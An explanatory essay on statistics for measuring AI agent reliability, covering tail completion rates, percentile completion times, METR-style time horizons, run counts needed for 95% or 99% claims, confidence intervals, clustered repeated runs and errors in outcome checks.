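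Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so the combined reliability score mostly repeats what accuracy already shows. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency alone is only about 0.43. It is therefore useful to publish the parts of the combined score separately, because some of them add information that accuracy doesn't provide.

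CoworkerBench has similar evidence. Its single-run scores closely follow a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, with a correlation of 0.93 over nine models. But the index is a poor guide to whether a model will keep information confidential. Over 15 models, its correlation with scores on confidentiality checks is 0.30, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. There were only 36 confidentiality checks, and the difference shrinks and stops being significant when Barres and colleagues exclude the models they used to select the tasks and newer versions of two of them. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that some kinds of failure persist as models improve in general.

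Some agents, such as brainstorming tools, shouldn't give the same output every time, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest dropping any metric that conflicts with an agent's purpose. They acknowledge that they used two benchmarks with one piece of agent software for each, relied on an LLM judge for safety, and chose metrics that others might reasonably have chosen differently. They also set the temperature to 0 where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings companies use. Devstral-2's score changed a lot when its software did, so an independent test with other software would be the most useful addition.

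### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how results change with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two kinds of agent software. The table gives the average score in the standard software, including credit for partly finished work.

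| Time a person would need | Software engineering | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The score halves between the shortest and longest tasks in software engineering but barely changes in document processing. Because these are averages, they show that agents do less well on long tasks in some fields, but not whether the agents became less consistent.

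Human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25 calls. Each call is another chance for the agent to make a mistake. If every step succeeds 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the run, an agent finishes 89% of six-step tasks and 67% of twenty-step tasks.

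Khanal and colleagues argue that real agents decline faster than this, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to build on it. They raise the success rate on short tasks to the fourth power to predict the rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. This predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized model, but it completed only 22%. The calculation underestimates their strongest models. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the short tasks, which predicts 74% on the long ones, but it completed 84.8%. Strong agents presumably notice and repair some of their mistakes.

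A company whose agent handles both quick lookups and long, many-step jobs should report their success rates separately, and sort tasks by the number of tool calls they need instead of the time they would take a person. Otherwise the average will depend mainly on how many quick lookups were in the test.

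## What a p95 or p99 completion rate can mean

Separate success rates for quick lookups and long jobs show where an agent is weak. A company with forty kinds of request may still want one number for the kinds its agent handles worst, like the p95 or p99 it already uses for response times.

A percentile of run results can only be a pass or a fail. The 5th percentile is a fail if the agent completes 93% of runs and a pass if it completes 96%, so it shows only whether the completion rate is above 95%, which is already clear from the rate itself. The direction is also confusing, because the worst response times are at the 95th percentile and above, while the worst completion rates are at the 5th and below.

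No standard defines "p95 completion rate". Three definitions are useful, but each needs its own name because their results have different units.

| Name | What the team fixes | What it reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail completion rate | A low percentile of groups of runs | A percentage | The 5th-percentile request type has a completion rate of 62% |
| Percentile completion time | A share of all started runs | A time, number of steps or cost | 95% of all started refund runs succeed within four minutes |
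| Completion horizon | A success rate | A size of task | The agent completes 95% of jobs that need about ten tool calls |

### Tail completion rate

To get a tail completion rate, a team sorts its runs into groups, such as request types, and calculates the completion rate of each group. It then puts the G rates in order, from the lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to the highest, $r_{(G)}$. The 5th percentile is

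$$r_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil 0.05\,G \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 request types this is the fifth-lowest rate. With 20 or fewer it is simply the lowest.

How requests are grouped can change the result greatly. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 requests over 20 working days, 500 a day. The requests are split equally among 20 types, and each of 5,000 customers sends two. The agent completes 97% of requests for 18 of the types, 60% of address changes and 10% of warranty claims. Its overall completion rate is 90.8%.

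| Group | Runs in each group | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | 500 | 10% |
| Customer | 2 | 50% |
| Day | 500 | about 88% |

The 10% is the rate for warranty claims. A customer with two requests can only have a completion rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. If requests reach customers at random, about 1% of customers have both requests fail and 17% have one fail, so the 5th-percentile customer is at 50%. If each customer had sent only one request, the figure would be 0%, because a single request can only score 0% or 100%. Daily averages hide the low rate for warranty claims because every day has much the same mix of requests.

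Request types are the best groups for deciding which work to give to staff. Days are better for finding outages, since a broken payment system lowers the completion rate for every request type at once. Customers are the right groups when a few large accounts send hundreds of requests each and one of them might have a very low completion rate.

A team also has to choose whether to weight groups equally or by traffic. If warranty claims were 1% of requests and address changes 2%, the 5th percentile completion rate across request types would still be 10% with equal weights. Weighted by traffic, it would be 97%, because the two bad types make up only 3% of requests. Equal weighting is better for finding faults, and weighting by traffic is better for describing what customers experience.

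Gaps this wide occur in real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on coding agents used inside the company. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A manager who knew only the 46% figure would underestimate the agents on the checks and overestimate them on the inference code.

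A percentile takes no account of how bad the groups below it are. Imagine two agents, each tested on 100 request types. The first has its five worst types all at 70%. The second has four types at 0% and the fifth-worst at 70%. Both have a 5th percentile of 70%. The mean of the worst 5%,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{(j)}$$

is 70% for the first agent and 14% for the second. Banks use the same calculation for investment losses and call it expected shortfall. It also rewards repairs that the percentile misses. If the second agent's four hopeless types improve to 60%, the percentile stays at 70% while the mean rises from 14% to 62%.

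A single wrong answer key can also pull down the mean. If the mean covers only five tasks, one task that no run can pass lowers it by up to 20 points, whereas the percentile moves at most one place along the list. The 1st percentile of 100 tasks is even more sensitive, because it is the result of one task, and one bad key sets it to zero. It makes sense to publish the percentile and the mean together, after someone has read through the lowest-scoring tasks.

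### Why the observed tail is too low

Low percentiles pick out bad luck as well as bad performance. Take agent A from the earlier example, which succeeds 90% of the time on each of 100 tasks, so that its real 5th percentile is 90%. A team runs each task five times. The chance that a given task passes three times or fewer is

$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 8.1\%$$

About eight of the 100 tasks will therefore show 60% or less. The fifth-lowest will almost always be exactly 60%, and the mean of the worst five will be around 57%. The team will report a tail completion rate of 60% for an agent that has no weak tasks, and may then spend a week looking for what the lowest-scoring tasks have in common.

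More runs per task reduce the error, but slowly. For the same agent, the fifth-lowest of 100 observed rates is typically:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Observed 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 82% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 85% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 88% |

The team can use fewer runs by retesting only the eight or so tasks with completion rates of 60% or below, 20 times each, for about 160 extra runs. If the agent was unlucky, the new runs will average about 90%. If the tasks are hard for the agent, the rates will stay low. The team has to leave the old runs out of the new estimate because it chose these tasks for their failures.

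Larger groups also help. If the 100 tasks belong to 20 request types with five tasks each, every type has 25 runs, and the lowest type will typically score 76% or 80% instead of 60%. However, grouping can hide a task that never works. A type with four tasks that always succeed and one that always fails scores 80%, about what the lowest type would score by chance for an agent with no particular weakness.

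The remaining option is a statistical model that separates true differences from luck. Let μ be the average completion rate and n the number of runs per task. Let ρ be 0 if every task has the same true rate and 1 if every task either always passes or always fails. Then the observed rates should have a variance of

$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With an average completion rate of 90%, five runs per task and no true differences between tasks, this gives a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A team that observes 13 points has no evidence that its tasks differ. If it observes 22 points, ρ is about 0.44, which means that much of the spread comes from real differences between tasks.

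To turn ρ into a percentile, the team has to assume a shape for the distribution of true rates. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which makes the full model a beta-binomial. For the agent with no weak tasks, the model correctly gives a 5th percentile of about 90%. Agent C, which always passes 80 tasks and passes the other 20 half the time, would produce the 22 points. Its real 5th percentile is 50%, but the model gives about 40% because a beta distribution doesn't fit those two clusters of tasks. Since the model corrects for luck but can still get the tail wrong, a team that uses it should publish the raw rates too.

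Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more elaborate version to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, with repeated runs of each. If a task's length determined the success rate and the runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the variation between those tasks is therefore real, and a team learns little from a seventh run of a task that has failed six times. On a suite like that, it is usually better to spend the money on new tasks.

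### Percentile completion time

Percentiles work without trouble on anything that varies along a scale, so a team can apply them to how long a successful run takes. The p95 completion time is the time by which 95% of all started runs have succeeded:

$$t_{95} = \min\left\{t : \frac{\text{runs that have succeeded by time } t}{\text{all runs started}} \ge 0.95\right\}$$

A failed run is never counted in the numerator, so it effectively has an infinite completion time. An agent that completes 93% of its runs therefore has no finite p95. This is correct, because fewer than 95% of those customers will get what they asked for, however long they wait.

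The common mistake is to drop the failures and calculate the percentile from the successes alone. For example, two agents might each receive 1,000 refund requests and work identically, except that the second gives up on any request that takes longer than two minutes.

| | Persistent agent | Agent that gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded within 1 minute | 600 | 600 |
| Within 2 minutes | 850 | 850 |
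| Within 4 minutes | 910 | 850 |
| Within 10 minutes | 930 | 850 |
| Never succeeded | 70 | 150 |
| p95 with failures dropped | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| p90 of all started runs | 4 minutes | none |
| p95 of all started runs | none | none |

Dropping failed runs makes the agent that fails 80 more customers look twice as fast. Across all runs, that agent has no p90, because fewer than 90% of them finish. A team whose agent has no p95 can report the highest percentile that exists, along with the completion rate.

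If the software stops any run still going at ten minutes, some of the stopped runs might have succeeded at twelve. The team then knows only that the p95 is above ten minutes, if it exists at all.

The same formula works for steps or money, with t as the number of tool calls or the amount spent. Steps are often the better unit for comparing agents, because elapsed time also depends on how busy the servers are. These percentiles are useful for setting limits and telling customers how long to wait. They are poor for budgeting because failed runs cost money too. A better figure for budgeting is the total bill divided by the number of completed requests.

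Published percentiles from real use often measure something slightly different from completion rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th barely moved, so a team watching the median would have missed the change.

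A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so a p95 or p99 turn duration is not a completion time. It also doesn't measure whether the work was any good. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The longest turns may include both impressive independent work and runs that were stuck until somebody noticed.

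A percentile from live use can also rise or fall while the agent stays the same, because the mix of users and their work changes. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A team comparing two months should therefore compare the same kinds of request.

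### Completion horizon

A completion horizon is the size of task at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. Nguyen and Fithian give the general definition. If $p(t)$ is the average success rate on tasks of size t, and it falls as t grows, the horizon at level q is

$$t_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

A shop could measure a job's size by the number of tool calls a correct run needs. Suppose its agent completes 99% of jobs that need up to five calls, 96% of jobs that need six to ten, and 91% of jobs that need 11 to 20. The 95% horizon is then around ten calls, and the shop might send longer jobs to staff. The 95% rate applies to jobs that need about ten calls. The completion rate across all jobs that need up to ten calls is higher because it includes easier jobs, and it depends on how many of those are in the test.

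The best-known horizon measures task size by human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, and put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work alone.

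METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task about six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, METR solves the equation for t:

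$$p\text{-TH} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.7. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4 and the horizon is about 33 minutes. At 99%, the term is 1/99 and the horizon is about 20 seconds, so an agent that completes half of all four-hour jobs reaches 99% only on jobs that take a person about 20 seconds or less. The next table keeps h at four hours and changes only the slope.

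| β | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 0.7 | 33 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1.0 | 60 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The 80% horizon changes by a factor of 2.5 between the top and bottom rows, while the 99% horizon changes by a factor of about 21. A small error in the slope would not matter for the headline figure but would make the 99% figure useless.

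Real fits have errors of that kind. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. A METR statistician then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the whole curve shallower. By the formula, the 99% horizon would have risen from 20 seconds to around four minutes.

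The statistician also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Even the 50% figure is uncertain at this level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. It is hard to design such short tasks and to time people doing them. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on broken tasks.

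One of the original paper's main authors estimated in a note for METR that the measurement would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The tasks need to be diverse because an agent that is 99% reliable fails on unusual things, which a narrow set may not include. The whole suite in METR (2026) had 228 tasks, fewer than one band would need, and 31 of them were eight hours or longer.

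Errors in the answer keys must also affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If 2% of the tasks in every band are impossible, the best possible agent scores 98% in each band, so its 99% horizon is zero. Given how many errors the audits of τ-bench found, few existing benchmarks could meet this requirement.

METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend over time, since its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR acknowledges in a note that they aren't fully independent. Better results on tasks that an agent usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve. Separate measurements on short tasks would be much better evidence, and a company can make them for its own agent if the agent's requests are short and similar.

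### What an 80% horizon says about a particular task

Tasks of the same length can have very different success rates, so an 80% horizon of 33 minutes doesn't mean that every 33-minute task has an 80% chance of success. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed around one-third, always failed around one-third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a task that takes a person two hours, it may fail on every retry.

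A task's length only partly predicts its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Where difficulty barely rises with length, a slight improvement in success rates can lengthen the horizon a lot. They conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

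Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, so "80% success at this length" can refer either to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random. At that level, the random task has a lower expected success rate, because hard tasks pull the average down by more than easy ones raise it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, calculated that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, differs about tenfold between the two meanings. For the strongest model in its data, the horizon was around 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and around five minutes for random tasks. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

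The reanalysis argued that METR had measured the average task and so overstated the horizon. METR staff replied that their curve comes from all runs of all tasks at each length, which makes it closer to measuring a random task, and the writer withdrew the claim about the average task. A METR statistician had also modeled the random task, and the model's 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's published ones. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that many tasks have only an expert's estimate of human time, not a measured one. The reanalysis counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which made the hard tail look longer than it is. Someone would make the same mistake by running 100 tasks five times each and treating the ones that failed more often by chance as hard.

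METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, a problem similar to leaving failed runs out of a p95. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included them, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The curves are therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do.

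### Newer measurements and real work

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) continued the measurements in November, and its full title includes the claim that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

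A horizon applies only to the kind of work tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Real software work can also differ from the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

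The estimates in that comparison are extrapolated from a general capability index, so they are less reliable than METR's measurements, and part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Another part may come from impossible requests, since no agent can complete 80% of short requests if more than one in five can't be done. But METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. A company deciding which jobs to hand over will learn more from a few hundred of its own past requests, sorted by size, than from any published horizon.

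## How many runs a 95% or 99% claim needs

A few hundred past requests are enough to support some claims about an agent but far too few for others. The simplest case is a test in which every run succeeds. Suppose the agent's true completion rate is p, and a team runs it once on each of n requests drawn at random from the kind it will handle. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n succeed is $p^n$. An agent that completes 90% of its runs has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence that an agent's completion rate is above 90%.

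The team can claim a completion rate of at least p once an agent at that rate would be unlikely to produce a clean record. The usual limit is 5%:

$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

To claim a 95% success rate with 95% confidence, a team needs 59 runs without a failure. A 99% claim needs 299 such runs, and a 99.9% claim needs 2,995. At this confidence level, an agent below the claimed rate would pass the test at most one time in 20.

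The rule of three is a shortcut. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when an agent may act without approval, uses the exact formula to replace a threshold of ten clean approvals that nobody had derived. Ten clean runs support only a failure rate below about 26%. It takes about 600 to support a rate below 0.5%, and even at 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

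### When some runs fail

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Allowing a few failures requires more runs but rejects fewer good agents.

| Failures allowed | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% | Runs for 99.9% | Chance that a 99.9% agent passes the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
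| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 | 99% |

A claim needs fewer runs at lower confidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing control software from outside vendors, lists 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs for a 95% claim at 90% confidence, with zero, one, two and three failures allowed respectively.

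The team has to choose its row before it starts testing. If it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, an agent at exactly 99% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again after every failure is much worse, because an agent at 99% will eventually produce 299 successes in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average.

A claim about the tail needs this many runs for every group. A shop that wants to claim a completion rate of at least 99% for each of its 20 request types needs 299 clean runs of each type, or 5,980 in all. An agent that completes 99.9% of every type would almost certainly fail at least one of those runs. If the test allows up to three failures per type, it takes 15,460 runs in all, and the same agent passes 85% of the time.

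Comparing two agents also takes more runs than testing one against a fixed figure. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if one model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same arithmetic applies to failed tasks.

### Intervals for rates close to 100%

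When a test contains failures, the team should report a confidence interval, the range of true completion rates that fit the result. The textbook version relies on the normal distribution, with $\hat p$ as the observed rate:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) works badly near 100% because it calculates the spread from the observed rate. If every run succeeds, the estimated spread is zero and the interval goes from 100% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so the interval misses the true rate at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

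The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed result. The standard deviation is calculated from each candidate rate, so the interval never has zero width. The Clopper-Pearson interval is built the same way, but with exact probabilities instead of the normal curve. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but is usually a little wider than necessary.

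| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

For 99 successes in 100 runs, the better intervals start just below 95%, although one failure in 93 runs was enough for a 95% claim in the earlier table. The results differ because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error between its two ends, while a claim of "at least 95%" uses only the lower end. With the whole 5% at the lower end, the Clopper-Pearson limit is 95.3%. Either method is valid, but a team should state which one it used.

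### Ten runs of the same task

All of this assumes a different request for every run. A team that runs 30 tasks ten times each also has 300 runs, but they contain much less information about other tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The measure of this is again ρ, which runs from 0 when tasks don't really differ to 1 when they differ as much as possible. With T tasks and m runs of each, the average is about as precise as it would be from this many independent runs:

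$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 30 tasks, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. If the agent completes 90% of the runs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, instead of the 3.4 points it would be if all 300 runs were independent.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question. They found values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents. With ρ at 0.5, a team can spend 300 runs in very different ways:

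| Tasks | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 150 |
| 60 | 5 | 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 19 |

The team can never get more than the equivalent of 60 independent runs by repeating the same 30 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding tasks rather than repeats. In their example, where tasks differ a lot in difficulty, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Elsewhere, however, they calculate a margin of error from the total number of runs, which is correct only when ρ is 0.

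Different questions can be as closely related as repeated runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Its ρ averages 0.90, so all its questions together give about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models are no longer distinguishable.

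The figure of 55 describes the precision of an average, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula. The zero-failure rule shows how wrong the result can be. An agent with a true completion rate of 95%, tested on 30 tasks ten times each, would have a 6% chance of no failures if its 300 runs were equivalent to 55 independent ones. In a beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.5, the chance is about 1%. If the agent always fails 5% of tasks and always completes the rest, the chance is 21%, because that is how often 30 random tasks include none of the ones it fails. The team can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so it can't use that record to choose between these assumptions.

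The safe solution is to count tasks instead of runs. If 299 randomly chosen tasks pass every run, the 99% claim holds for any value of ρ. Thirty tasks are too few to support even a 95% claim this way.

### Resampling by task

For records that contain failures, the practical remedy is to resample whole tasks. The team draws 30 tasks at random from its 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the completion rate across all ten runs for each draw. It repeats this 10,000 times and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the rates. The range of the remaining rates is the 95% interval. Resampling the 300 runs individually would make the interval much too narrow, because it would treat runs of the same task as independent when they tend to fail together.

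*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, has 16 tasks of one kind and ten of another, with three runs of each task. It resamples in two stages, first drawing 16 and ten tasks to keep the proportions, then drawing three runs within each chosen task. Software libraries now include tools for repeated runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents one such library, cites earlier work in which standard errors that account for repeats were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

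Resampling doesn't help when every run passed, because every resample then contains only passes and the interval again runs from 100% to 100%. Resampling is also unreliable when only one or two tasks have failed, which is common for agents near 99%. In both cases the team should go back to counting tasks.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Many teams test their agent after every change and need a decision from each test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts based on the 95% Wilson interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

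Bhardwaj's example is an agent that must complete 85% of its runs and completes 90% of those in the test.

| Successes | Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93% | Pass |

The agent passed by one success, since 179 would have left the verdict inconclusive. An agent with a true completion rate of 90% has only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing with 200 runs, and needs about 360 runs for an 80% chance. A team that requires 99% needs 381 runs without a failure under this rule, more than the 299 above, because the rule uses the lower end of a two-sided interval.

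The third verdict is valuable because an ordinary test would have recorded 45 of 50 as a pass. But a team that gets it may keep adding runs until the verdict changes, which leads to more false passes, just as extending the 299-run test does. Bhardwaj therefore also offers a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for checking results after every run. It takes about 54 runs on average to tell a 90% agent from an 80% one, compared with about 100 for a fixed test with similar error rates. A pass is evidence that the agent is better than 80%, but it doesn't establish 90%, because an agent at 85% will often pass too.

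AgentAssay assumes independent runs. This is reasonable because it gives a verdict on one scenario at a time, and repeated runs of a single scenario are independent if nothing carries over between them. But 200 runs of the kettle refund don't measure how reliably the agent handles warranty claims.

### Rare damage

Some failures are serious enough for a team to test for them separately. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change the settings of a computer network, where a careless command can cut off customers unrelated to the request. Its preregistered analysis plan uses the rule of three to set the number of runs needed to claim that an agent causes such damage in fewer than 1% of runs, which is a few hundred for each combination of conditions. Every run uses a new variant of the request in a newly generated network, so the runs are not repeats of a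 few tasks.

Bracciale and colleagues have so far published only a pilot, with 20, six or four runs for each way of controlling the network. No run caused any damage, but by the zero-failure rule the true damage rates could still be as high as 14%, 39% and 53%, respectively. Six runs were enough to show a much larger effect. On one task, agents typing raw commands failed all six runs, while agents using a restricted set of service requests completed all six. The researchers' standard, taken from telephone networks, is about one damaging run in 100,000. Confirming that rate would take some 300,000 runs without damage.

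The claim a clean record supports also depends on what happens between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing several milestones in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets past it. Success is the bad event here, so a clean record means the agent never got past any milestone.

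One analysis uses a published record of ten failed attempts at each of four milestones to calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is 169 by a formula and 185 by a longer computer calculation. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the answer is ten. The record is compatible with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, and the limit is lower when progress is kept because the agent then needs any four successes rather than four in a row.

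A shop has the same problem with a fraudster who must get past four checks to obtain a refund. If the fraudster has to start over in each new conversation, the shop's test record covers many more attempts than if the agent remembers which checks the fraudster has passed. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the record doesn't test this assumption.

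### Errors in the outcome check

More runs reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of a faulty outcome check. If the check wrongly fails 1% of good runs, a perfect agent scores 99% and a 99% agent scores about 98%. If it wrongly passes 1% of all runs, a 99% agent can score 100%. So a team that knows only that 1% of its verdicts are wrong can't confirm 99% completion, because even a perfect score is consistent with a true rate of 99%, and the limited number of runs pushes the lower limit below that. The audits of τ-bench found error rates well above 1%.

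*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation between the true completion rate θ and the observed one:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of good runs that the check passes, and $q_0$ is the share of bad runs that it fails. Suppose the check passes every good run but fails only one bad run in five. An agent that completes 95% of its runs then scores 99%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a figure close to one in five for the kinds of failure an LLM judge recognised in live transaction agents.

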